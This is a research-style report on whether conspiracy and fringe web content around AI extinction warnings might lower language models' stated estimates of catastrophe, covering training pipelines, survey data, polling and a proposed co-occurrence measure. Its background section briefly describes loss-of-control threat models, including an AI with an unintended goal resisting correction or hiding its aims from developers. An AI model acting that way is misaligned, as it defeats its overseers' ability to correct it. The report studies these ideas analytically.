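# How web training data may shape language models' judgment of AI risk: the effect of fringe and conspiracy content around the topic

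## Background: web text, training data and the question of credibility

Large language models are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn much of their information from public web pages. Many of those pages warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The warning appears in scientists' research papers and major newspapers, but versions of it also appear on websites that promote conspiracy theories. A person who keeps hearing a claim from unreliable people may come to doubt it, even if reliable people make it too. It is not known whether something similar happens in language models. If so, a model will state a lower probability of catastrophe than it would have if the unreliable sites had never mentioned the subject, a reduction called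 a credibility discount.

### From web page to answer

Training data usually begins with a crawler, a program that downloads web pages under rules its operators set. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages maintained by a small nonprofit. Mozilla (2024) examined 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on it. Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data for GPT-3, an early and influential model from OpenAI. The archive covers only part of the web. Most of its pages are in English, and some large sites, including The New York Times, block the crawler. Its operators also deliberately keep objectionable material so that researchers can use the archive to study subjects like hate speech.

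Developers filter web pages before training, and the text that remains is the corpus. They remove duplicates and try to cut harmful content. One popular method that Mozilla describes keeps only pages that resemble a reference collection of supposedly good text, and another removes any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Neither method checks whether a page is true, so a fluent conspiracy article without obscenities can pass both.

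Next comes pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model works through the corpus and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training lowers is

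$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This formula does not refer to truth, so a false sentence counts exactly as much as a true one of the same length. But every prediction depends on the text before it, so any clue to a page's source, such as the site's name or headline style, can improve the prediction of what follows. A model could therefore learn something about how reliable sources are without anyone setting out to teach it.

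Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, made every stage of this process open to inspection for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl. The next stage, called midtraining, added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens prepared the model for long documents. The result was a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not yet behave like an assistant.

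Post-training supplies that behavior. The team trained the version called Olmo 3 Think first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks where success earned a reward. For the larger of the two model sizes, the team spent about 47 days on the base model and about 9 on post-training. Even in that short time, a developer can teach an assistant how to handle contested subjects, so the assistant may speak about AI risk quite differently from its base model.

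Outsiders can rarely trace this path for the best-known commercial models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, says that public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited and that transparency about training data is inconsistent. Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer, so a fringe page can affect an answer even if the model was never trained on it.

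### The claim of AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe discourse is all text that asserts, disputes or reports the claim that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It includes both warnings and columns that mock the idea. The quoted wording comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability of this outcome. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, later put the same question to 241 language models.

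The main form of the claim concerns loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They list three conditions: the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The second condition is the least intuitive, but it can arise by accident because training can instill a goal the developer did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A far more capable system with an unintended goal might resist correction. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI will never acquire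 the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

Other forms of the claim attribute the harm to misuse, accidents or competition. In misuse, a person deliberately directs an AI system to do harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. In an accident, neither the user nor the AI system intends harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from such mistakes much less likely than from misuse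 or from systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. Hendrycks and colleagues give accidents more weight and trace them to organizations, since a laboratory with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous system or suppress its staff's concerns. They also treat competition as a separate cause, because companies and armies under pressure from rivals may deploy systems they know to be unsafe.

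### Conspiracy theories and source credibility

*Understanding Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Uscinski and colleagues, 2019) defines a conspiracy as a secret plot by two or more powerful actors. A conspiracy theory explains important social or political events by alleging such a plot. The allegation may be true, since real conspiracies such as Watergate do occur. A later review, *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023), drops the requirement that the actors be powerful. It defines a conspiracy theory as an allegation that two or more actors coordinated in secret and that what they did is of public interest but not widely known. Under either definition, a story in which a hidden elite builds AI to reduce the world's population is a conspiracy theory, but the claim that AI might escape human control is not in itself one, because it alleges no secret plot.

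Douglas and colleagues warn that the label "conspiracy theory" signals irrationality and can discredit valid concerns. A newspaper column that dismisses AI warnings as a conspiracy theory puts the label beside those warnings in a respectable source, so a model could learn to associate the two without being trained on any conspiracy sites.

In this report, a fringe source is a domain (a website identified by its address, such as nytimes.com) that published credibility lists rate as conspiratorial or persistently unreliable. This classification depends on the site's record, while whether a particular text is a conspiracy theory depends on what it alleges. A fringe site may reprint an accurate news report about AI, and a reliable newspaper may describe a conspiracy theory in detail to refute it.

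Source credibility is how much a source's statements deserve belief, or how much people think they do. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for predicting the credibility of websites, divides it into trustworthiness, competence and level of activity. It adapts this division from *Dimensions for Evaluating the Acceptability of Message Sources* (Berlo, Lemert and Mertz, 1969), which investigated the criteria audiences apply and named the three parts safety, qualification and dynamism. A source can rate high on one part and low on another. For example, a conspiracy site that posts forty articles a day is very active but neither trustworthy nor competent. An AI laboratory that warns about its own products is competent, but readers may suspect its motives.

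### Four meanings of "web neighbor"

The claim that AI warnings are close to conspiracy theories on the web can mean four things, and some of these kinds of closeness carry over into a model's training better than others.

Discussion of AI risk and conspiracy content come into most direct contact when they appear on the same page, as when a commenter under a news story about AI brings up a plot to depopulate the earth. Both are then part of one document, and the model is trained to predict one from the other.

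An article on AI and an article on secret vaccine programs may be connected only because the same site published both. If the developer feeds pages to the model as separate documents, the only link left between them is what their text has in common, such as the site's name or a recognizable house style.

Kondrup and colleagues used Common Crawl to map links between websites for three months around the 2024 US election. Each monthly network contained 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links. Common Crawl's plain-text files, however, contain only the body text of each page. A model trained on these files gets the words of a link but not the address behind it, so dense linking between sites can leave almost no trace in training.

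Finally, two texts may share vocabulary even when their pages have no connection. A sober essay and a paranoid one can both discuss extinction, secretive companies and elites who ignore the public. Since a model learns from words, training mostly preserves this kind of closeness, as long as the pages are in the training data.

A site's links and wording carry information about its credibility. Kondrup and colleagues trained programs to predict domains' credibility scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the judgments of six expert sources. Giving every domain the average score produced a mean error of 0.167. On the December 2024 data, the programs cut the error to 0.118 using only a site's text, 0.128 using only its links, and 0.111 using a combination of the two. These moderate gains concern whole domains and do not show that a particular claim becomes suspect because of the words around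 it.

### What a credibility discount requires

For fringe sources to lower a model's stated belief in AI catastrophe (what it answers when someone asks, with no assumption of an inner conviction), four things must all hold:

1. Closeness on the web. Warnings of AI catastrophe sit near fringe material in at least one of the four senses, and more so than text on ordinary subjects does.
2. Survival into the corpus. Crawling and filtering leave enough of that closeness in place.
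3. Association in training. The model ties the claim itself to its unreliable sources and treats it as less likely for that reason.
4. Expression in answers. The tie still affects what the model says after post-training.

If each of the four steps had an even chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a one in sixteen chance. The third step is a stronger assumption than it may seem. A model can learn that conspiracy sites often predict an AI takeover without concluding anything about whether a takeover is likely, just as people routinely learn what horoscopes predict without believing them.

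If any step fails, fringe content will probably have no effect. Credible coverage may also outweigh it. Alternatively, fringe content could increase a model's belief in AI risk. Kondrup and colleagues note that psychological studies have found that repeated exposure strongly influences how credible people find a claim. Something similar could happen in a model, since each copy of a warning, whatever its source, is another example from which the model learns to produce it.

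To tell these outcomes apart, suppose a researcher trains three otherwise identical models. The first corpus includes a batch of AI warnings from fringe sources, the second omits the batch, and the third attributes the same warnings to credible sources. Call the probabilities of catastrophe that the models then state $p_{\text{fringe}}$, $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{credible}}$. A credibility discount means that the fringe warnings lower the stated probability, so $p_{\text{fringe}} < p_{\text{none}}$. Finding only that $p_{\text{fringe}} < p_{\text{credible}}$ would not be enough, because fringe warnings might still raise the stated probability, but by less than credible ones do. If $p_{\text{fringe}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ were equal, the result would be ambiguous, because the effects of repetition and distrust might cancel out.

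No study found so far tests all four steps together. The closest controlled experiment on the later steps is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models on corpora that differed in their text about AI. The differences changed how the models behaved, and the effects weakened but persisted through post-training. The team varied whether AI systems in the text acted well or badly, and measured which actions the models chose in test scenarios. It did not vary the reliability of the sources or measure how probable the models said a catastrophe was. Kauk, who did measure stated probabilities, thinks they likely reflect training data and developers' later choices, and proposes checking whether models trained without the published estimates still give similar probabilities.

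## What warnings of AI catastrophe share with conspiracy theories, and where they differ

People who warn of AI catastrophe and people who spread conspiracy theories about AI use much of the same vocabulary, since both write about humanity losing control, secretive companies and the end of the world. This overlap makes it plausible that their writing is close together on the web in at least one of the four senses of closeness, which is the first step toward a credibility discount. But the two groups usually blame different things and offer different evidence. A model that learned those differences could tell their claims apart despite the shared words.

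### Plots and accidents

A warning about misalignment, the problem of unintended goals that the coin experiment illustrated, needs no villain. A conspiracy theory needs plotters.

In September 2017 the American radio host Alex Jones told his audience that a rogue AI program was trying to take over. Salon's *Alex Jones, Mike Cernovich warn of dangers of brain-eating robots* (2017) quotes him as saying that the computer was "already warring humans against each other with the race narrative". He said it was also bringing in "Islamicists" as part of this effort. Mike Cernovich, who appeared with him, predicted tiny "quantum A.I. bots" that someone could send into a person's brain unnoticed. Jones replied that the military had already spent about 20 years giving troops a virus that eats parts of the brain and calling it an anti-stress vaccine.

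Like a misalignment warning, this story features a machine that escapes human control. But Jones's machine is already secretly steering immigration and racial conflict, while people in the military hide what they do to soldiers. The story attributes events that listeners already know about to a hidden cause. In Salon's account, neither man offered evidence that a listener could check.

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, is harder to classify. Salon reported that on his podcast in 2025 he called AI leaders the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" and named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He said "the most irresponsible people" were building the technology in pursuit of eternal life, money and power. Bannon blames people with bad motives, but his charge is more a moral accusation than a conspiracy theory because he relies on what the executives say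 in public and alleges little secrecy.

Joe Allen, a conservative writer on AI, told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally. He thought Bannon was more literal in calling transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, a blasphemy. Allen put Jones on the fringe of the right, among people who take the singularity "entirely too seriously". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and progress runs out of control. Allen placed conservatives who neither know nor care about the technology at the other end, and many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims, who feel "enormous apprehension", in between.

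The idea Jones takes too seriously has an academic history. In a 1993 paper, the mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that by 2030 people would be able to build a machine more intelligent than themselves and that a cascade of further progress would follow, an argument that doesn't involve anyone wishing harm.

The same is true of the case that AI safety researchers make. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected objections to the warnings and answered them. One objection is that superintelligent machines are too distant to worry about. They reply that making such machines safe may take longer than building them, so a long wait is no reason to delay. Another objection compares the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. They quote an answer that the comparison fails because developers are already spending heavily on more capable AI, and that a better analogy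 would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without asking what people would breathe there.

A reader can dispute each premise of these arguments. The two also admit large gaps in knowledge, writing that "no researcher or engineer knows the actual take-off speed", meaning how quickly AI would pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Their tone is less careful when they sort opponents into "skeptics" and "denialists" and attribute the objections to mistaken thinking. But they decline to judge whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive, whereas conspiracy theorists often treat critics as part of the plot.

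The table compares the misalignment argument with two kinds of conspiracy story.

| | Misalignment warning | Story of an elite plot | Jones's rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Future AI could escape human control | Powerful people will use AI to enslave humanity | An AI program already manipulates society |
| Agent | A system with an unintended goal, and developers who are careless or under pressure | A hidden group with a shared purpose | The program itself, with human accomplices |
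| Evidence | Experiments, arguments about incentives, forecasts | Leaders' wealth and remarks, read as signs of a plan | Current events, read as the program's work |
| Typical words | alignment, extinction, superintelligence, control | elites, surveillance, world order, control | takeover, bots, virus, control |

Warnings of AI catastrophe and conspiracy theories overlap somewhat in practice. Some versions of the misalignment warning add that a capable system might hide its aims from its developers. This is the closest the argument comes to a plot, although one machine acting alone is not a conspiracy. The warning also shares a weakness with conspiracy theories, because the absence of visible harm so far does not refute it. Conspiracy theorists say the plotters hide their work, and people who warn of catastrophe say the disaster lies in the future. The second explanation is more reasonable,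 but it means that researchers have to rely on small experiments because they cannot observe the event itself.

Vocabulary is the least useful feature for telling the texts apart, partly because people on each side quote the other. Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and Salon lists the remark among the reasons he features in right-wing critiques. Bannon cited the AI companies' own leaders to show how drastic the change would be. A transcript of his podcast therefore contains much of the same language as a newspaper interview with those leaders would.

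Some of this closeness comes from the technology. In RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), the behavioral scientist Douglas Yeung called AI "ready-made for conspiratorial thinking". Nobody can fully explain how the models reach their answers, which invites speculation, and the developers are large companies that many people already distrust. People who warn of catastrophe point to the same two facts. Yeung ends with a joke that conspiracy believers will turn out to be right if AI becomes self-aware and acts on its own. Even a commentary from a respected research institute thus treats loss of control as a conspiracy believer's idea.

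### What the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale measures

Psychologists who study belief in AI conspiracy theories have to decide which statements count as conspiratorial. For their questionnaire, the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, drew on conspiracy theories on social networks and studies of people's worries about AI. They wrote 49 statements on five themes: global control, disinformation, human labor and intelligence, the arms race, and personal relationships. One was "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". They cut five statements after expert review and 14 more after a statistical analysis of which answers went together, leaving 30.

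In May and June 2024, 788 adults in Turkey rated the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team recruited them through internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp, so the sample does not represent the country. Their average age was 25.

People who believe in conspiracies in general tend to score higher on the scale, but most of the variation in scores has other sources. Scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.51 with scores on a short test of general conspiracy belief, which means the two share about 26% of their variation (the square of the correlation). For the Global Control statements, the part of the scale closest to AI catastrophe, the correlation was 0.44 and the shared variation about 19%.

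Fear of AI may be one of them. Lin and colleagues also gave participants three measures of AI anxiety, which correlated with the full scale at 0.56 to 0.65 and with Global Control at 0.48 to 0.52. In this sample, then, the full scale correlated slightly more strongly with anxiety about AI than with belief in conspiracies.

Graduates also scored higher than people with only a high school education, averaging 3.75 against 3.51. That is odd for a conspiracy scale, given the research Lin and colleagues cite in which people who think analytically are less likely to believe conspiracy theories. The differences between educational groups were not statistically significant on Global Control, so this result does not settle much about catastrophe. The averages for the whole sample are more informative. They were about 3.7 on the full scale, well above the neutral score of 3, and about 4 on the statements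 about the arms race. Either most of these young adults believe in AI conspiracies or many of the statements express ordinary worries.

The wording of the statements favors the second reading. The general conspiracy test includes the statement that someone is concealing evidence of alien contact. *Believing in or Denying Climate Change for Questionable Reasons* describes a longer version of the test, which includes the claim that a "small, secret group of people" makes all major world decisions. Unlike these two, the statement about AI ruling humans involves no secrecy, and a safety researcher could agree with it on the basis of published arguments. Other statements in the AI pool do name a group, including one that, in its revised form, puts a "handful of humans" behind an AI-controlled world order.

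The article identifies the eight remaining Global Control statements only by code (GC1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12), so readers can't tell whether the one about ruling humans is among them. Its introduction says that concerns that AI will destroy the human species "have turned into conspiracy theories". The article seems to classify statements by how alarming they are, without requiring a plot, so the scale probably measures a mixture of conspiracy belief and mainstream worry. A researcher could separate the two by giving people matched statements, such as "AI will escape human control" and "a secret group will let AI escape human control", and checking how strongly agreement with each correlates with general conspiracy belief.

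Some evidence also suggests that the public does not separate them. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, divided AI conspiracy theories into those in which powerful people misuse AI and those in which AI itself seeks control. They asked 300 Americans about both, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.78. But the statements about AI itself were not typical misalignment warnings. One of them, "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity", describes AI as already having a hidden purpose. A statement from the other set, that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, describes something a person might have read about in a reliable newspaper.

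### How autonomy raises suspicion

Zhao and colleagues then tested what makes people more suspicious of AI. Across four studies with 1,897 participants, they focused on autonomy, which is how far a system can operate without human instructions, and interdependence, by which they mean how far its interests match those of its users.

In the opening survey of 300 people, those who saw AI as more autonomous agreed more with conspiracy statements (a correlation of 0.32), and those who saw its interests as matching human interests agreed less (−0.19). Agreement was not significantly related to how intelligent they thought AI was.

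A survey cannot show the direction of causation, so the team then ran three experiments. Participants read a description of a fictional AI product and rated conspiracy statements about it from 1 to 7. One statement was that governments or corporations used the product to gather personal information and control society. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a description in which the product did or did not need users' input and served either the users or the company behind it.

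| Product and country | Participants | Average rating, low autonomy | Average rating, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping recommender, US | 400 | 2.83 | 3.74 |
| Banking chatbot, US | 400 | 2.59 | 3.13 |
| Shopping recommender, US and China | 797 | 2.73 | 3.43 |

Higher autonomy raised agreement every time, by roughly 0.35 to 0.6 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Serving the company instead of the users had a similar effect. Every group still averaged below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant became less dismissive of the conspiracy statements but did not come to believe them. Chinese participants agreed with them less than Americans did, apparently because they worried less about privacy.

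The team thought that autonomy works by making AI seem a threat to society. One experiment supported this explanation only for autonomy, another only for interdependence, and the third for both. An analysis that pooled all the studies also supported it for both.

These findings matter for warnings of catastrophe because those warnings center on autonomy. An accurate article about systems that act without human instructions describes the same property that raised suspicion in the experiments. Some readers might go on to suspect hidden controllers and post that story in the comments, though this is conjecture. The experiments used invented shopping and banking products and threats to privacy, and they did not ask about human extinction.

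Conspiracy believers may also read such an article differently. VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026), a summary of Zhao's research, reports that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs are more likely to attribute intentions, feelings or conscious motives to AI. A safety researcher who writes that a system "pursues a goal" may mean only that training has shaped its behavior in a certain direction, but these readers may take the phrase to mean that the machine wants something and is hiding it.

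### The charge that the warnings are themselves a conspiracy theory

Some critics apply the conspiracy label to people who take advanced AI seriously. In the MIT Technology Review essay *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) sees parallels between conspiracy thinking and the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at any intellectual task. Heaven calls AGI "a dream, unmoored from reality". HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes one of the essay's interviewees, the anthropologist Jeremy Cohen, who connects the popular image of AGI with the religious imagery found in conspiracy theories.

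Heaven's essay criticizes belief in AGI, including the hope that it will bring paradise. A few weeks later, the Genetic Literacy Project ran its opening under a different headline. *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) calls that fear "just another conspiracy theory". The new headline mentions only the fear, so the label applies to a narrower belief than the one Heaven criticized.

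Other critics compare the warnings to religion. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, writes that the predicted apocalypse is "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. *The Myth of AGI*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that definitions of AGI suit either the finances of the people trying to build it or the mystique of "fringe ideologies". According to a Lawfare review of Becker's book, writers such as Vinge imagined an AI that develops its own goals and discards humanity, a vision Becker considers terribly wrong.

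Warnings of AI catastrophe do resemble religion, as Bannon's horsemen show, and this may explain why they hold people's attention, but it does not show that they are false. Forecasts of nuclear war also resemble stories of the apocalypse, and people judge them by looking at missiles and treaties. To dismiss the AI warnings, a critic has to show that the systems they describe are impossible or controllable.

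A third group of critics says the warnings serve somebody's interests, but they disagree about whose. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that many warnings from the AI industry are effectively marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money and gain status. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* charges that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to "prop up and speed along industry development".

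In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). The next day David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the industry, for instance with rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks also said the company was damaging startups.

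By November the charge had grown. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, covered Sacks's claims about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which the Fortune headline summarized as a $1 billion plot to brainwash the public. If that summary is fair, Sacks answered the warnings with something much closer to a conspiracy theory than the warnings were, because he alleged that a coordinated group with a hidden purpose was deceiving the public.

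Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's Amodei rebutted Sacks's claims and presented his position as in line with Vice President JD Vance's. LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman also defended the company. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy had already answered an older version of the charge, that safety research is a scheme to collect money. They point out that there are few safety researchers, and argue that even if the problem proved easy and all of them lost their jobs, humanity would be better off than if nobody had looked into it.

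That reply works better for researchers than for companies, which have much more money at stake. The best defense of the companies comes from a critic, Acemoglu. While calling the warnings marketing, he also told Salon that AGI, which he had once thought attainable within 60 years, might arrive sooner because the technology had improved. A company can profit from a true warning, so we can't conclude from its motives that the danger is unreal, though they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

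### How mainstream the concern has become

News coverage and polls show that concern about AI extends beyond the small group that critics imply when they call the warnings marketing or a conspiracy theory. But when news writers describe AI as dangerous, they often mean something less drastic than extinction.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Daily Mail. The articles were from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A program labeled each sentence that mentioned AI with "frames", the types of situation that particular words call up. For example, "warn" calls up a situation with a speaker and a topic.

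The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the warning frame became three times as common relative to the others. The number of articles with a danger frame rose from roughly 300 in the first half-year to more than 2,200 in the second, mainly because the sites went from an average of 132 articles a month to 842.

Many of these articles had nothing to do with catastrophe. The program would also count artists who warn against AI-generated images. Two people read 400 of the sentences with danger frames to identify the dangers. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds, and much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. The share describing broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. These sentences could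 most easily fit either a sober warning or a conspiracy theory, because they leave out how the harm would happen.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, examined millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how society should use it. The third includes whether to slow development or speed it up. They also describe an earlier study by Gilardi and colleagues that divided AI news into four narratives, including existential risk. In both studies, concern about AI catastrophe appears as one position in an ordinary public argument.

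The most direct evidence comes from American polls from 2026. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the first group was only about twice as large as the second. Concern was common in both parties, at 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

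In September 2026 a Quinnipiac University poll asked about catastrophe itself: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but the answers don't show how likely they think the outcome is, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something with a 1% chance of happening. The question also introduces the idea of a threat to survival, which some people might not have raised themselves.

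If nearly three quarters of a population worry that AI could threaten human survival, agreement with the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale's statement about AI ruling humans will not distinguish the conspiracy believers among them, at least in the United States. Some conspiracy theories are popular too, so popularity alone does not make a claim respectable. But the Quinnipiac question mentions no plot, and people can answer yes without suspecting anyone.

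Other American polls had similar results. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults held that view. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The parties differ more on how serious the risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. YouGov's respondents sign up for its panel themselves, and Roser excluded polls that use this method because it can produce biased results.

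Americans' views on AI are not typical of the world. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that in 34 of 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People can feel positive about AI and still fear a catastrophe, so the polls do not contradict each other. But training data drawn mainly from English-language pages probably overrepresents American worries relative to world opinion.

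## Measuring how close the two kinds of text are on the web

Warnings of AI catastrophe share vocabulary with conspiracy theories, but that does not show how often the two appear together on the web. A researcher could measure this by finding the documents about AI catastrophe in a web corpus and comparing the fraction that come from fringe sites with the fraction for the whole corpus. No one appears to have published such a count. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how conspiracy and misinformation sites link to each other and to mainstream news, none of which covered AI specifically.

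### Calculating lift

The researcher starts with a corpus in which every document has kept its web address. A keyword search, or a program trained on labeled examples, picks out the documents that assert, dispute or report the claim of AI catastrophe. The researcher then looks up each document's domain in a published credibility list and marks it as fringe or not. The last step is to divide the fringe share among documents on AI catastrophe by the fringe share in the whole corpus. The result is the lift:

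$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{fringe} \mid \text{AI catastrophe})}{P(\text{fringe})}$$

A lift of 1 means that fringe sites are exactly as common among documents on AI catastrophe as in the corpus generally. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a corpus of 10 million documents:

| Subject (invented numbers) | On fringe sites | On other sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 600 | 19,400 | 20,000 |
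| Anything else | 99,400 | 9,880,600 | 9,980,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |

Fringe sites supply 3% of the documents on AI catastrophe and 1% of all documents, so the lift is 3. If the subject were unrelated to the kind of site, we would expect about 200 fringe documents on it instead of 600. Still, 97% of the documents on AI catastrophe come from other sites.

The lift means that, in this corpus, a document about AI catastrophe is three times as likely as a random document to come from a fringe site. A model could learn this association in training because it helps to predict text. But 97% of the documents about AI catastrophe come from other sites. That is about 32 for every fringe document, and they could easily outweigh it.

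A large fringe share can also occur with a lift of 1. In that case, if 30% of the whole corpus came from fringe sites, 30% of the documents on AI catastrophe would too. A model might then give less weight to the warnings, but no less than it gave to text on any other subject.

The lift is also 3 in the other direction. AI catastrophe is the subject of 0.6% of the fringe documents and 0.2% of all documents. So even with this lift, a regular reader of fringe sites would seldom come across the subject.

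The choice of comparison also affects the result. Much of the web is shopping pages, recipes and manuals, while fringe sites mainly cover public affairs, so almost any political subject might have a lift above 1. To find out whether AI catastrophe is unusual, a researcher should also calculate the lift of other alarming subjects, such as pandemics and climate change.

*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) contains a small precedent for comparing topics. In its data, low-credibility domains appeared in 3.77% of tweets on COVID-19 and 1.69% of those on climate change, a ratio of 2.2. These shares may differ from those on the web because people choose which links to tweet. But comparing AI warnings with other topics in this way would be more informative than a single lift.

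The researcher should also repeat the calculation with tokens in place of documents, since models train on tokens and fringe posts may be much shorter or longer than other pages. It would also help to repeat it with each domain left out in turn. If 500 of the 600 fringe documents came from one site, the lift would mostly reflect the topics that site covers.

Lift, as defined here, measures closeness by shared site. The same formula can measure closeness within a page if the researcher replaces "fringe" with "mentions a conspiracy theory".

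### Deciding which sites are fringe

Researchers usually rely on organizations that rate sites rather than judging the sites themselves. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes two. NewsGuard, a company, scores news sites on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content and correct their errors, and treats a score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a 10-point scale, where 7 or more means "low" or "very low". The researchers used both so that their results would not depend on one organization's definition.

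*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 domains. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and the researchers concluded that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others. They then combined the ratings into one score from 0 to 1. Natural News, a site known for anti-vaccination conspiracy theories, scored 0.00. Infowars, Alex Jones's site, scored 0.05, Breitbart 0.30, Fox News 0.53, The New York Times 0.86 and Reuters 1.00.

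Raters can agree on the order of sites but still differ on where the fringe begins. If a researcher calls every site below 0.60 low quality, the label covers 80% of the domains that one group of professional fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those that the organization Ad Fontes Media rated. Part of the gap arises because the two groups rated different sites, but raters also disagree about the same site. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, received 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers, so it would count as fringe only under the fact-checkers' ratings.

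Another problem is that one of the six sources lists only unreliable sites, so the team gave the top score to every site missing from it. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com has a 1.00 for that source, although Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.11 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.00.

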